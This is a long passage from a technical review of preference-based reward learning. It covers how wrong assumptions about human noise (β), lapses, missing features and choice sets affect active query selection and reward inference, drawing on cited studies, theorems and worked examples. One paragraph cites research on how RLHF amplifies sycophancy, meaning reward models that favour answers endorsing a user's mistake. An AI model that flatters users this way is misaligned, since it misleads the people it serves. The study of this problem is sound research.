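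This problem is clearer in a linear regression experiment from the same paper. Increasing the assumed standard deviation of the noise from 100 to 1,000 eliminated the extra error from active selection. The improvement was nearly the same when the researchers kept the measurement points that the low-noise model had chosen, so better choices of points did not cause it. But with a weak prior, the assumed noise level barely affects the fitted line. It mainly affects the score, because a standard deviation ten times as large makes the penalty for a given error 100 times smaller, so the line may have been almost as wrong as before.

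The paper also tests a logistic learner that fits a straight line where the true relationship is a curve. Active questions did worse than random ones at all three assumed values of β, though the gap narrowed as β fell. This learner could rescale its weights to compensate for a wrong β, so the assumed value probably mattered mainly through the prior.

### Robots with only β wrong

Ghosal and colleagues tested a wrong β on its own in the simulations described earlier, where a robot could request demonstrations, comparisons or stop signals. The simulated people followed the assumed choice formula exactly. The table shows which step benefited most from the true β.

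| True β for demonstrations, comparisons and stop signals | Default β | Where the true β mattered most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 10 and 1 | 1 | Selecting requests |
| 1, 0.5 and 0.1 | 10 | Interpreting responses |

In the first case, the default β made comparisons look no more reliable than demonstrations. When the robot did select comparisons, underestimating their β caused relatively little harm, as in the experiments without active selection.

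In the second case, the robot mostly requested demonstrations, the most reliable type, even with the default β, so correcting its selection changed little. But it interpreted them with a β ten times too high, which made its reward estimates poor.

A third case combined the two problems. Comparisons were the most reliable feedback type, and the default β was too high for all three types. The robot needed the true β to select comparisons, and interpreting them with the default did more damage than in the first case.

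The selection errors in these simulations were mainly about which type of feedback to request, so near ties need not have played any part.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a user study in which seven people each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. The screen showed how many points each colour of tile was worth, so the rewards were assigned rather than the participants' own preferences.

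The researchers made the demonstrations deliberately difficult. Participants steered with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and the agent kept sliding in its last direction if they did nothing. For comparisons they had unlimited time, and the screen showed how many steps each route spent on each colour. For each reward function, the researchers estimated β from a person's feedback on the other four, which gave 35 trials in total. They then compared this fitted β with the default of 1:

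| Feedback used | p-value for the difference between fitted and default β |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.02 |
| Comparisons | 0.34 |
| Active selection from both | 0.0001 |

The fitted β did better with demonstrations and with active selection. However, the t-test treated the 35 trials as independent, although they came from seven people, each of whom probably made similar mistakes across trials. The p-values are therefore likely too small.

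Participants also gave all their feedback before the analysis began, so the robot selected from a small set of recorded responses instead of asking new questions. Its advantage with a fitted β may largely come from learning to avoid the awkward demonstrations. People answered the comparisons almost perfectly, so the study gives little information about the effect of a wrong β when comparisons are hard.

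### Moral choices and missing features

*On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated choices such as which of two patients should receive a kidney. The learner assumed that people add up weighted features of each patient. It asked 5 to 50 questions about patients with 3 to 15 features. The researchers then measured its accuracy on 1,000 new comparisons, averaged over 50 simulated people.

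They compared random questions with two active rules. The boundary rule asked the question closest to a predicted tie, while the other rule maximised expected information gain. The researchers then made the assumed reward wrong in three ways:

- **Tree-shaped preferences.** The person used if-then rules, such as giving priority to patients over 50. With few features, both active rules did about as well as random questions or worse. With many features, information gain was marginally better after 30 questions.
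- **Interactions.** The weight on one feature depended on another, as when a patient's number of dependents matters more if the patient is young. Active questions helped when there were far fewer interactions than features.
- **Missing features.** The person considered information that the learner did not have. The more features were missing, the smaller the advantage of active questions.

Large errors in the reward mostly cancelled the benefit of active questions in these simulations, instead of making them much worse than random ones.

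Keswani and colleagues also added two kinds of noise to people who did use a weighted sum. One kind, response noise, shifted the reward difference in each answer by a random error drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. Information gain still beat random questions when this noise was high, but the boundary rule lost its advantage as the noise grew, as expected if noisy answers affect near-tie questions most. The learner fitted its weights with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary between the two answers and has no β to misspecify, so the result shows the effect of the amount of noise, not of a wrong assumption about it.

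With preference noise, the person's weights varied randomly from one question to the next. Neither active rule beat random questions at almost any level of this noise. One likely reason is that preference noise grows with the difference between the options:

typical error = noise setting × length of feature difference / √(number of features)

Doubling every feature difference doubles both the reward difference and the typical error, so the question is no easier to answer. An information-gain rule that uses the same noise level for every question would wrongly predict reliable answers when the options are very different.

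The two experiments also differed in the amount of noise, which may explain part of the contrast between their results. If features are spread evenly over their range of 1 to 10, a preference-noise setting of 1 adds about four times as much error to a typical comparison as a response-noise setting of 1.

In other simulations, the person's preference weights changed after 10, 20 or 30 answers, while the learner assumed they were fixed. With five features, the information-gain rule often recovered and overtook random questions. With ten features, both active rules often did no better than random questions, or did worse, because their choices depended on outdated answers.

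People sometimes answer the same moral question differently. Keswani and colleagues cite *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), a study in which people answered six kidney-allocation questions repeatedly over ten daily sessions. On some questions, 10–18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

### Coin tosses in a ranking task

Lapses did surprisingly little harm in a simulation of essay grading in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026). Simulated assessors compared two essays at a time, and the learner used the comparisons to rank all the essays. The assessors followed a probit curve, while the learner assumed a logistic one. The learner also estimated the overall spread in quality, so it could correct the scale, leaving only the small difference in shape between the curves.

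The researchers varied the noise in each essay's perceived quality from almost zero to 10, while true quality had a spread of 15. If quality follows a bell curve, an assessor judges about 90% of random pairs correctly when the noise is 5, and about 81% when it is 10.

They then replaced some of the answers with coin tosses, which the learner's model did not allow for. With ten essays, 100 comparisons and noise of 5, replacing 30% of the answers had almost no effect on the ranking. In the median run, two of the 45 pairs (about 4.4%) were in the wrong order, with or without the coin tosses.

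The table shows how many answers the researchers could replace before the median ranking error exceeded a target. The entropy rule selects the pairs whose outcome is most uncertain. The separation rule selects pairs to spread the estimated qualities apart relative to their uncertainty.

| Noise | Entropy rule, 10% target | Separation rule, 10% target | Entropy rule, 5% target | Separation rule, 5% target |
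|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 50% | 50% | 40% | 30% |
| 5 | 30% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| 10 | 20% | 0% | Missed target | Missed target |

At the highest noise level, neither rule met the 5% target even without coin tosses.

The slope of the choice curve at a tie helps explain the tolerance for lapses. A ranking depends heavily on close pairs, and replacing 30% of answers with coin tosses makes the curve 30% flatter at the tie without moving it. This has the same effect on very close pairs as raising the noise from 5 to about 7. Doubling the noise to 10 halves the slope, and it raised the entropy rule's median error from about 4% to 9%.

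The measure also hides some of the damage, because lapses can shrink large differences in quality without changing the order of the essays.

**The best rule depended on the noise level.** Across the numbers of essays and comparisons tested, the entropy rule gave the best rankings up to a noise level of 5, but the separation rule did better at 10. With ten essays and 100 comparisons at that level, the median error was about 9% for the entropy rule and 7% for the separation rule, a difference of one pair in 45. Jayasinghe and colleagues suggest that the entropy rule wastes questions on pairs that are uncertain only because the answers are noisy.

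However, the entropy rule did better than the separation rule on another measure at the highest noise level. For this measure, the researchers checked how accurately the learner estimated each essay's probability of taking each rank, and scored it on the essay whose probabilities the learner got most wrong.

*Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) tested active questions in a human–robot simulation, using a rule that targets unresolved boundaries between preferences. Noise increased the benefit of these questions. With this rule, a flexible reward model kept improving, while a linear one stalled with more than 10% of its predicted preferences wrong. The form of the reward seems to have limited the linear model more than the choice of questions did.

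### Human labels and language models

Simulations are common because testing every algorithm on people would be slow and expensive. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built the *B-Pref* benchmark, with simulated teachers who are irrational in many ways. It measures both performance and robustness to these irrationalities, and they used it to compare design choices such as how to select informative questions.

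Results with real labels have been less encouraging. Zhou and Biyik ran their main experiments with error-free simulated answers, then tried preference labels from a crowd of annotators. None of the methods predicted the human labels well, and none did better with active questions than with random ones. Wrong assumptions about noise could be a cause, but so could combining different people's preferences, because the method assumes a single annotator.

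Active selection does not always help, even when the answers are perfect. In one comparison by Zhou and Biyik across 12 simulated robot tasks, their method did worse on average with active questions than with random ones because of poor results on two tasks.

Two recent tests on language models reached different conclusions. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the model generates new answers for comparison during training. The paper tested only one active method, which chose prompts by entropy and then filtered pairs of answers by their difference in reward, on models with up to 7 billion parameters. It attributes the result to the variety of answers available and to what the models had already learned in pretraining.

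*ActiveUltraFeedback* reports much better results from active selection. Its two new rules favour pairs with a large predicted difference in quality, which is roughly the opposite of seeking near ties. The resulting datasets matched or beat static baselines with as little as one-sixth of the annotations. This suggests that easy comparisons can be useful for training. But a large difference in quality may also give the model a better example to imitate, so it is unclear from this experiment how much of the gain, if any, came from avoiding noisy answers.

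### Why the results differ

The last section distinguished errors that flatten the choice curve from errors that move the tie, the point where a person is equally likely to choose either option. Giving extra weight to losses moves the tie, because an even chance of winning or losing $10 then seems worse than no bet. Random answers only flatten the curve. This difference may explain why active learning tolerated so many random answers in the essay simulation but did badly with gambles.

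The gamble learner had 100 answers from which to estimate one unknown, so random questions were enough to estimate it well and active questions could reduce the error only slightly further. Bias then accounted for more of the remaining error. In the moral simulations, the learner had at most 50 answers from which to estimate as many as 15 weights, so good questions helped more and could compensate for some bias.

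Active selection can also fail when there is very little data, because the learner needs a reasonable model to recognise an informative question. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) cites benchmarks from other areas of machine learning in which random selection beats well-known active methods if the budget is small and there are no labels to start from. Wrong answers both distort the model and lead the learner to choose worse questions.

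Accuracy and ranking error depend only on which option the learned reward ranks higher, so errors in the reward's scale don't affect them. Log probability can detect the overconfidence that results from such errors. Regret, which Ghosal and colleagues used, reveals an error only if that error makes the robot act differently.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies isolates the effect of choosing near-tie questions when only β is wrong. Ghosal and colleagues changed only β, but their robot also chose between types of feedback. The gamble learner had the wrong theory of value, the boundary rule in the moral simulations did not assume a β, and the essay learner could correct its own scale.

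A direct test would use simulated people whose choices follow the logistic curve with a known β, and a reward with a fixed scale. The robot would ask only comparison queries, and the researchers would vary the assumed β separately for choosing questions and for interpreting answers. They would compare near-tie, random and information-gain questions, and record the size of the robot's errors and how often its 95% intervals contain the true reward.

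## How far reward error can be bounded by error in the human model

Experiments have yet to isolate the effect of a wrong β on near-tie questions, but several theorems address the more general question of whether a nearly correct model of human choice leads to a nearly correct learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one theorem in which it does not and another in which it does. Both concern a person who demonstrates a task and a learner that picks the maximum-likelihood reward.

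### Two distances between human models

Hong and colleagues measure the error in a human model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a comparison that the user answers with the first option with probability p, when the model predicts q, it is

KL divergence = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the user picks the first option 62% of the time and the model predicts 73%, the divergence is 0.028 nats. A demonstrator makes a choice in every state of the task, so the researchers need a way to combine the divergences:

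- The **worst-case divergence** is the largest value in any state, under any reward function.
- The **weighted divergence** is the average over the states the person visits, under the true reward only.

### A tiny model error that ruins the estimate

The instability theorem applies when actions are continuous, such as how hard to push a lever. For any assumed model and any dataset, there is a possible human whose worst-case divergence from the model is as small as one likes, but whose true reward is far from the learned one.

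Hong and colleagues construct this human by starting with the assumed model and choosing a reward far from the learned one. They greatly raise the probability of the exact actions in the dataset, but only under that reward. Each increase covers only a tiny interval around an observed action, so the divergence barely changes even though the observed actions become the ones this human is most likely to take.

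According to the theorem, the squared error is more than half the largest squared distance between any two rewards. The proof guarantees only a quarter of that squared distance, because an estimate in the middle of the range is never further than half the range from the truth. This is still a very large error.

Hong and colleagues consider such a human unlikely, because the bias must match the dataset exactly. The construction also fails for a single comparison, which has only two possible answers and therefore no tiny interval to exploit. With a divergence of 0.001 nats, the probability of an answer can differ from the model's by at most about 2 percentage points.

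### A bound based on curvature

The stability theorem states that

average squared reward error ≤ (2/c) × weighted divergence

The constant c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks. Hong and colleagues assume strong log-concavity, which means that the log probability of every action, as a function of the reward's parameters, curves downward by at least c in every direction. A small error in the human model can move the peak far only if the likelihood is nearly flat around it.

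Even sensible behaviour can violate this assumption. In one of the paper's examples, set on a 3-by-3 grid, moving up is the best action when the reward parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

The published proof has a gap. In its last step, it averages over the actions the person would take if the learned reward were true, although the data come from a person with the true reward. With unlimited data, a shorter argument gives the same bound:

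1. The learner's average loss under any reward is the divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions under that reward, plus a constant.
2. The learned reward minimises this loss. If the loss has a curvature of at least c, it is higher at the true reward by at least c/2 times the squared reward error.
3. This excess cannot be larger than the divergence at the true reward, because the divergence at the learned reward is never negative.

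This version requires only that the assumed model have curvature on average over the data. It therefore covers a logistic learner whose user lapses, even though that user's own curve is not log-concave.

Neither version includes sampling error. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) considers a learner that cannot observe the whole situation. It separates the reward error into one term from errors in the learner's beliefs about what is hidden and another from the limited number of comparisons.

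### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested the relationship between error in the human model and error in the inferred reward in three small gridworlds, where a demonstrator could take a long route past lava to a goal or stop early for a smaller reward. The learner had to infer the reward for reaching the goal. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, and others were myopic. In both cases, small errors in the human model came with small errors in the inferred reward.

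The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The learner inferred the pad's position from demonstrations by players who either misjudged the effect of the engines or had not finished learning the game.

For the human test, 10 people played a version with simpler controls. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true human, then mixed it with a near-optimal player to create assumed models of varying accuracy. The reward error fell as the model approached the imitated human. Since the error had to approach zero once the two matched, the more informative result is that small model errors did not cause large reward errors.

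In every test, the learner had only one unknown number to infer, so the tests could not show what happens when the data provide a lot of information about one part of the reward and almost none about another.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds can be far too loose to be useful. With the gridworlds' five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, their formula gives an upper bound of 500 nats for a person whose own discount factor is 0.97.

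### The bound applied to comparisons

A single logistic comparison gives information about only one combination of weights. If the weights change without changing the reward difference, the probability of each answer stays the same, so the likelihood is flat in that direction. With two or more unknown weights, c is therefore zero for every comparison, and the theorem as Hong and colleagues state it does not apply.

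The shorter argument still works because it uses the curvature of the average loss over all the questions. If half the questions vary one feature by one unit, half vary another by one unit, and all are close to 50–50, then c is 0.125. If only 1% of the questions vary the second feature, c falls to 0.0025, and the same average divergence allows a squared error 50 times as large.

With one unknown and an assumed β of 1, the curvature from a question is p(1 − p) × contrast², which is also its Fisher information. The table applies the bound to the plate robot's user, who favours 6 m/s. In the first two rows, the user's β is half the assumed value. In the last two, the assumed β is correct, but the user's slight lean towards the first option adds 0.1 to the log-odds of picking the faster speed.

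| Error in the model | Question (m/s) | Divergence (nats) | c | Largest error the bound allows (m/s) | Actual error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β too high | 6 or 4 | 0.028 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| β too high | 5.1 or 4.9 | 0.0003 | 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Lean ignored | 6 or 4 | 0.001 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Lean ignored | 5.1 or 4.9 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The bound is almost exact in these cases. When β is wrong, switching to nearly identical speeds makes the divergence about 90 times smaller, but the estimate is just as far off. When the robot ignores the lean, the divergence is about the same for both questions, but the error is ten times larger for the nearly identical speeds. With "5.01 or 4.99?", the same lean would push the estimate to the robot's upper limit of 10 m/s. Comparisons can therefore be unstable even when the human is not adversarial. Balanced questions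 about very different speeds avoid this problem because their contrast is large.

The curvature is also small for very easy questions, because p(1 − p) is close to zero when an answer is almost certain. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) studies how sensitive one predicted preference is to changes in others. If people choose A over B 99% of the time and B over C 1% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model predicts an even split between A and C. Raising the first figure to 99.9% raises the predicted rate of choosing A over C to 91%. The paper proves that models of choices among more than two options are less sensitive in this way.

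*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* contains a related bound on the average reward gap between two groups of answers, such as those that endorse a user's mistake and those that correct it. If every true and fitted probability lies between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted ones are wrong by ε on average, the learned gap falls short of the average true log-odds by at most ε/(δ(1 − δ)). For an average error of 2 percentage points, the bound is 0.22 when δ is 10% and 2.0 when δ is 1%.

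The acquisition rule determines which comparison questions count towards the weighted divergence, just as a demonstrator's behaviour determines which states count. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that a Bradley–Terry fit minimises the KL divergence averaged over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. It also shows that learning is more efficient when preferences are clear and the comparisons connect the options well. If two groups of options are never compared with each other, for example, the data cannot determine the reward gap between them, and c is zero.

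A model can therefore pass a test on one set of questions and fail on the questions an active learner chooses. Suppose the plate robot's user has an indifference threshold of 1 and otherwise fits the model. The divergence is zero on "9 or 1?", where the reward difference is 4. On "6.5 or 4.5?", the difference is only 0.5, so the user picks either option with equal probability. The divergence rises to 0.031 nats, and the estimate converges to 5.5 m/s.

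The bound also ignores the direction of each error. When the assumed β is twice the true value, the errors cancel if the robot asks "6 or 4?" and "8 or 6?" equally often, but not if it asks the first question three times as often as the second. The bound is 0.53 m/s in both cases, while the exposure calculation distinguishes them.

A human model that fits the data well does not guarantee a small reward error, because the divergence in the bound is measured at the true reward, which the designer does not know. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) describes a population in which 70% of people slightly prefer one option and 30% strongly prefer the other. Standard reward learning picks the majority's option, however strongly the minority feels.

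For example, suppose a 70% majority prefers A by 1 unit, the minority prefers B by 10, and everyone has a β of 1. The average reward is 2.3 units higher for B, but 51% of the pooled answers favour A. A Bradley–Terry model matches that percentage exactly by giving A a slightly higher reward. At the true average reward, the divergence is 0.58 nats, but it can't be detected from the pooled answers.

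### Which errors leave the ranking intact

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which errors in a model of behaviour are harmless, given unlimited data. The answer depends on what the reward is for:

- To find the best policy, a learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour needs only a person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often.
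- To rank all policies correctly, the same learner can tolerate a wrong β but no other error.
- A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't tolerate any error, even if it only needs the best policy.

The condition for finding the best policy does not extend to comparisons, because the theorem requires a model that can reproduce the person's behaviour exactly, and a logistic model often cannot do this across many pairs. In Xing's example, the majority was right about every pair, but the fitted model still ranked the wrong option first.

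A learner that does not assume a particular curve can sometimes avoid this restriction. Kallus gives conditions under which the reward can be identified up to its scale and a constant for each prompt, even if the curve is unknown. Every answer must follow the same increasing curve, and the comparisons must link at least three options and include very small reward differences. The proof uses the fact that, for options A, B and C, the reward difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C, which would no longer hold if some differences were stretched more than others.

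In later work, Skalse and Abate measure the distance between rewards by how differently they rank policies. They prove that no continuous model of behaviour can guarantee a nearly correct ranking, even if the person behaves almost exactly as assumed. The simplest reason is that a person who barely cares about the outcome acts almost at random, so a tiny change in behaviour can make the opposite reward fit.

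They object that Hong and colleagues measure reward error by the difference in parameters. Doubling every reward changes the parameters a lot but leaves the ranking the same, while two tiny rewards with opposite signs have similar parameters but opposite rankings. They also criticise the assumptions that only one reward fits the data best and that the likelihood is strongly log-concave.

The two papers reach different conclusions about myopia because they allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues' bound shrinks steadily with the error in the discount factor, while Skalse and Abate prove that even a tiny error can be disastrous. A bonus for entering a room and a penalty for leaving it can cancel exactly at one discount factor, and then they don't affect behaviour, however large they are. At a slightly different discount factor they no longer quite cancel, and if they are large enough, the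 remainder can outweigh everything else in the reward.

When a learner allows every possible reward, it can add such bonuses without changing the likelihood. This makes c zero and Hong and colleagues' bound infinite, so the results are consistent.

### Safer errors about what the person considered

Some errors in a human model do more harm than others of similar size. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies a robot that is wrong about which options a person considered. In its example, a shopper buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they did not notice the cheaper packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging.

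The researchers simulated demonstrations in four gridworlds, with 24 cases for each kind of error. The table shows average regret relative to a robot that knew the correct set of options, so a negative value means the error happened to help.

| Options the robot assumed | Did the person consider the best option? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Only some of the person's options | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.04 |
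| Some of the person's options and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the person's options and others | No | 0.23 |
| Some of the person's options and others | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero for every kind of error, but a few cases in the last row were disastrous, with regret as high as 24.7. In such cases, the person's choice could be the worst option in the robot's assumed set, which would lead the robot to learn the opposite of the truth.

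Freedman and colleagues suggest that the robot should assume the person considered too many options rather than too few. When the person had considered the best option, this made the robot underconfident instead of overconfident, much as guessing a low β often does. But this assumption can still be harmful. In their one realistic example, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, the robot assumed they had considered others too, and the regret was 0.67.

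This kind of error is less likely with comparison queries because the robot knows which two options it showed. It can still occur if the person looks at only one of them.

### How accurate the model has to be

A small model error guarantees a small reward error only if the possible rewards are limited and the questions give enough curvature in every direction that matters. The required accuracy then depends heavily on the questions. Suppose the plate robot's user favours 5 m/s, so the model predicts an even split on each question below, and the designer wants the estimate to be within 0.5 m/s of the truth. According to the bound, the user's true choice probability can differ from 50% by up to:

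- 31 percentage points for "9 or 1?"
- 12 points for "6 or 4?"
- 1.2 points for "5.1 or 4.9?"

A designer can estimate the curvature from the assumed model and the questions asked so far, and so detect when the robot starts relying on questions that require an implausibly accurate model. The divergence is harder to estimate because doing so requires some independent knowledge of the person's true reward. The bound also covers only the estimate itself, so it does not rule out overconfidence in that estimate.

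## Estimating the noise and the reward together

A designer can let the robot learn β from the same answers it uses to learn the reward, instead of guessing β. This makes β a nuisance parameter, which the robot has to account for to get the reward right even though the designer isn't interested in β itself.

A person's answers cannot determine both β and the reward's scale, however many the robot collects, because doubling one and halving the other leaves every predicted answer unchanged. This is harmless if the robot serves one user and only needs to find the best speed, but not if it has to weigh one person's reward against another's. Suppose Ana prefers 6 m/s to 4 m/s with log-odds of 1, and Ben prefers 4 m/s to 6 m/s with log-odds of 0.6. If both have a β of 1, moving at 6 m/s gives the higher total reward, by 0.4. If Ana's β is 2 and Ben's is 0.5, Ana gains only 0.5 from the faster speed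 and Ben loses 1.2, so 4 m/s is better by 0.7. Their answers are the same in both cases, so the scale has to come from some other source.

### Fixing the size of the reward

The simplest solution is to fix the scale of the reward by convention. The plate robot's designer did this by setting the weight on −v²/4 to 1. The log-odds of picking the faster speed are then β(s − 5) for "6 or 4?" and β(s − 8) for "9 or 7?", where s is the favourite speed. The earlier user picked the faster speed in 62% of answers to the first question and 27% of answers to the second, which correspond to log-odds of 0.5 and −1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives 3β = 1.5, so β is 0.5 and s is 6 m/s. Answers to only one of the questions would leave both β and s unknown, so whether the robot can learn β depends on which questions it asks.

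For a reward with many weights, we can fix the scale as before, by requiring the weight vector to have length 1. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) use a rule of this kind in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* to infer rewards and temperature from how two opponents play a game. Their method first estimates the reward divided by the temperature, then rescales the result to the required length. When they assumed lengths from a tenth of the true length to ten times it, the estimated direction stayed accurate, and only the scale of the reward and the temperature changed.

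The same two steps work for comparisons. In the earlier two-feature example, a robot that assumed β = 3 and left the length free learned weights of 0.20 and 0.27. Stretching them to length 1 gives the true weights, 0.6 and 0.8, and reduces β to its true value of 1. The length constraint distorted the weights earlier only because the designer had also fixed β.

However, the estimated β depends on the convention. If every user's reward is defined to have length 1, a user who cares twice as much about everything looks the same as one who answers twice as reliably. The convention therefore cannot settle the dispute between Ana and Ben.

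### Several annotators with one reward

If several people judge by the same reward, their answers reveal the ratios of their βs. *Relatively Rational* (2024) uses this to estimate a shared reward and each trainer's relative reliability without separate calibration data. In a simulation where trainers advised an agent on its actions, the method worked better than assuming all trainers were equally reliable.

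Suppose Cleo picks 6 m/s over 4 m/s in 73% of answers and Dev does so in 62%. Their log-odds are 1 and 0.5, so if they share a reward, Cleo's β is twice Dev's, however large the reward difference is. A second question, such as 9 m/s or 7 m/s, can test whether they share a reward. If both like 6 m/s best, their log-odds of picking 9 m/s will be −2 and −1, which is the same ratio. If Dev is as reliable as Cleo but likes 5.5 m/s best, Dev's log-odds will be −2.5. But no comparison can show whether Dev is half as reliable or cares half as much.

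The annotators' questions also have to overlap. If Cleo answers only questions about speed and Dev only questions about tilt, doubling Dev's β and halving the weight on tilt leaves the probability of every answer unchanged. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) prove that the answers determine the rewards and the ratios of the βs under two conditions. The comparisons must link all the options, and a chain of shared questions about options with unequal rewards must link all the annotators.

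Their model also allows a negative β, for an annotator who consistently prefers the worse option. This lets the robot reverse such answers instead of discarding them, but it adds an ambiguity, because flipping the sign of the reward and of every β leaves the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues start training with a reward of zero everywhere, so that every annotator initially has equal influence and the majority determines the sign of the reward. With three reliable annotators and one who answered in reverse, this found the right sign in all 200 simulated runs. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it found the wrong sign every time. The method therefore assumes that reliable annotators outnumber reversed ones.

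**An algorithm for many workers.** *Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) estimates a reward for each option and a β for each worker. In the steps below, d is the current reward estimate for the option a worker chose minus the estimate for the one they rejected.

1. For each answer, calculate x = βd and a weight κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), or 1/4 if x is zero. These weights replace the logistic log-likelihood with a quadratic function, which is easier to maximise.
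2. Keep the rewards fixed and set each worker's β to Σd / (2Σκd²), summing over that worker's answers.
3. Keep the βs fixed, solve a set of linear equations for the rewards, and shift them so that their average is zero.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values settle.
5. Rescale the rewards to a root-mean-square of 1, change the βs to compensate, and return to step 1 until nothing changes.

For example, suppose a worker has answered four questions, each with a reward difference of 1, and got three right. If β starts at 1 and the rewards stay fixed, step 2 gives a β of 1.08. A second round gives 1.10, the value at which the logistic model predicts 75% correct answers. β would be zero for a worker with two right answers and negative for a worker with only one.

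Each round makes the observed answers more probable, but the algorithm can stop at a solution that is not the best one.

On a dataset of 250,249 judgments about which of two faces is older, the algorithm ordered 79.21% of pairs correctly, compared with 79.01% for a plain Bradley–Terry model. On a smaller dataset about the difficulty of reading passages, the figures were 69.59% and 68.04%. The gain on faces may be small because the dataset's creators had already removed workers who failed easy test questions. When Shejole and colleagues added simulated spammers, up to 44% of the workforce, the plain model's rankings became much worse, while the algorithm's rankings remained accurate.

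In simulations without reversed workers, joint estimation helped when data were plentiful but reduced accuracy somewhat when data were sparse. The face dataset has about 61 answers per worker. If the rewards follow a bell curve and a worker's β is 1, 61 answers to random pairs give a standard error of about 0.3 on β, even if the rewards are already known. The passage dataset has 19 answers per worker, which raises the standard error to about 0.5.

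### Known rewards and absolute ratings

Ghosal and colleagues fit β using calibration tasks, in which the designer knows the reward and therefore its scale. If someone correctly answers 73% of questions in which the options differ by one point, their β is 1 per point.

Using this β elsewhere assumes that the person is equally reliable in both settings and that the two rewards use the same units. The second assumption held in the gridworlds because every reward vector had length 1. It is harder to justify for the plate robot, since there is no set conversion between points in a game and the value of a faster robot. Calibration also requires people to answer extra questions. Shejole and colleagues note that crowdsourcing platforms often test workers on questions with known answers, but that such questions may be unavailable or expensive.

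Absolute ratings offer another source of scale. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, assume that people's judgments of a chatbot answer follow a bell curve with mean r and standard deviation s. Comparisons alone cannot determine r and s, because multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number changes no choice probability. The researchers therefore add two yes-or-no labels, or anchors, which record whether an answer is above a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal scores of the two proportions of "yes" labels, then

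s = (τ₂ − τ₁)/(z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of judgments put an answer above the first and 50% put it above the second, z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, so the reward r and the noise s are both 1. If only 69% put it above the first and 50% still put it above the second, r is still 1 but s is 2. This works only if people consistently apply the thresholds, which define the unit, and if their judgments vary as much when they rate as when they compare.

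Anchored reward models did better than Bradley–Terry models in most of the reported tests, but the gains may come from extra information about quality in the anchor labels. These labels came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, so they contain information about quality as well as scale, which the baselines did not receive. The results also varied by benchmark. After training on the MultiPref dataset, one anchored model scored 80.4% on RewardBench, compared with 71.7% for Bradley–Terry, but 58.2% on PPE-P, compared with 59.3% for Bradley–Terry.

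### When attention varies from pair to pair

All these methods assume that β follows some simple pattern, such as one value per person. Xing shows what happens without such a restriction. If attention and defaults can both vary by pair, any reward function fits the data perfectly, because the defaults can absorb whatever is left:

default = observed log-odds − attention × reward difference

In the earlier example with options A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, A over C and B over C are about 0.4, 0.4 and 2. Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 for A, B and C reverse the order of the options, but they still reproduce all three log-odds if attention is 1 and the defaults for the three pairs are 1.4, 2.4 and 3.

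Ruling out defaults makes it possible to recover the order of the options, but not the sizes of the differences between their rewards. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 for options A, B and C fit the choices if attention is 0.4 for A versus B, 0.2 for A versus C and 2 for B versus C. Rewards of 10, 1 and 0 fit equally well if attention is about 0.04, 0.04 and 2. A larger dataset or a more flexible reward model does not help, because each choice depends only on attention multiplied by the difference in reward.

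If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, comparisons that link all the options determine the reward up to its scale and an added constant. Constant attention is not enough when there are defaults, because they may come from a lean that depends on the option, such as the preference for longer answers described earlier. A Bradley–Terry model can then fit perfectly and still learn the lean as part of the reward.

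Other measurements, such as response time, may help. In the experiment with tilted bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average to judge a tie and 1.4 seconds to judge the largest difference, so response time gave some information about the size of a difference. But the experiment did not include large differences that were deliberately made hard to notice, so it does not show that response times can distinguish such differences from near ties.

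### How an extra unknown can mislead the robot

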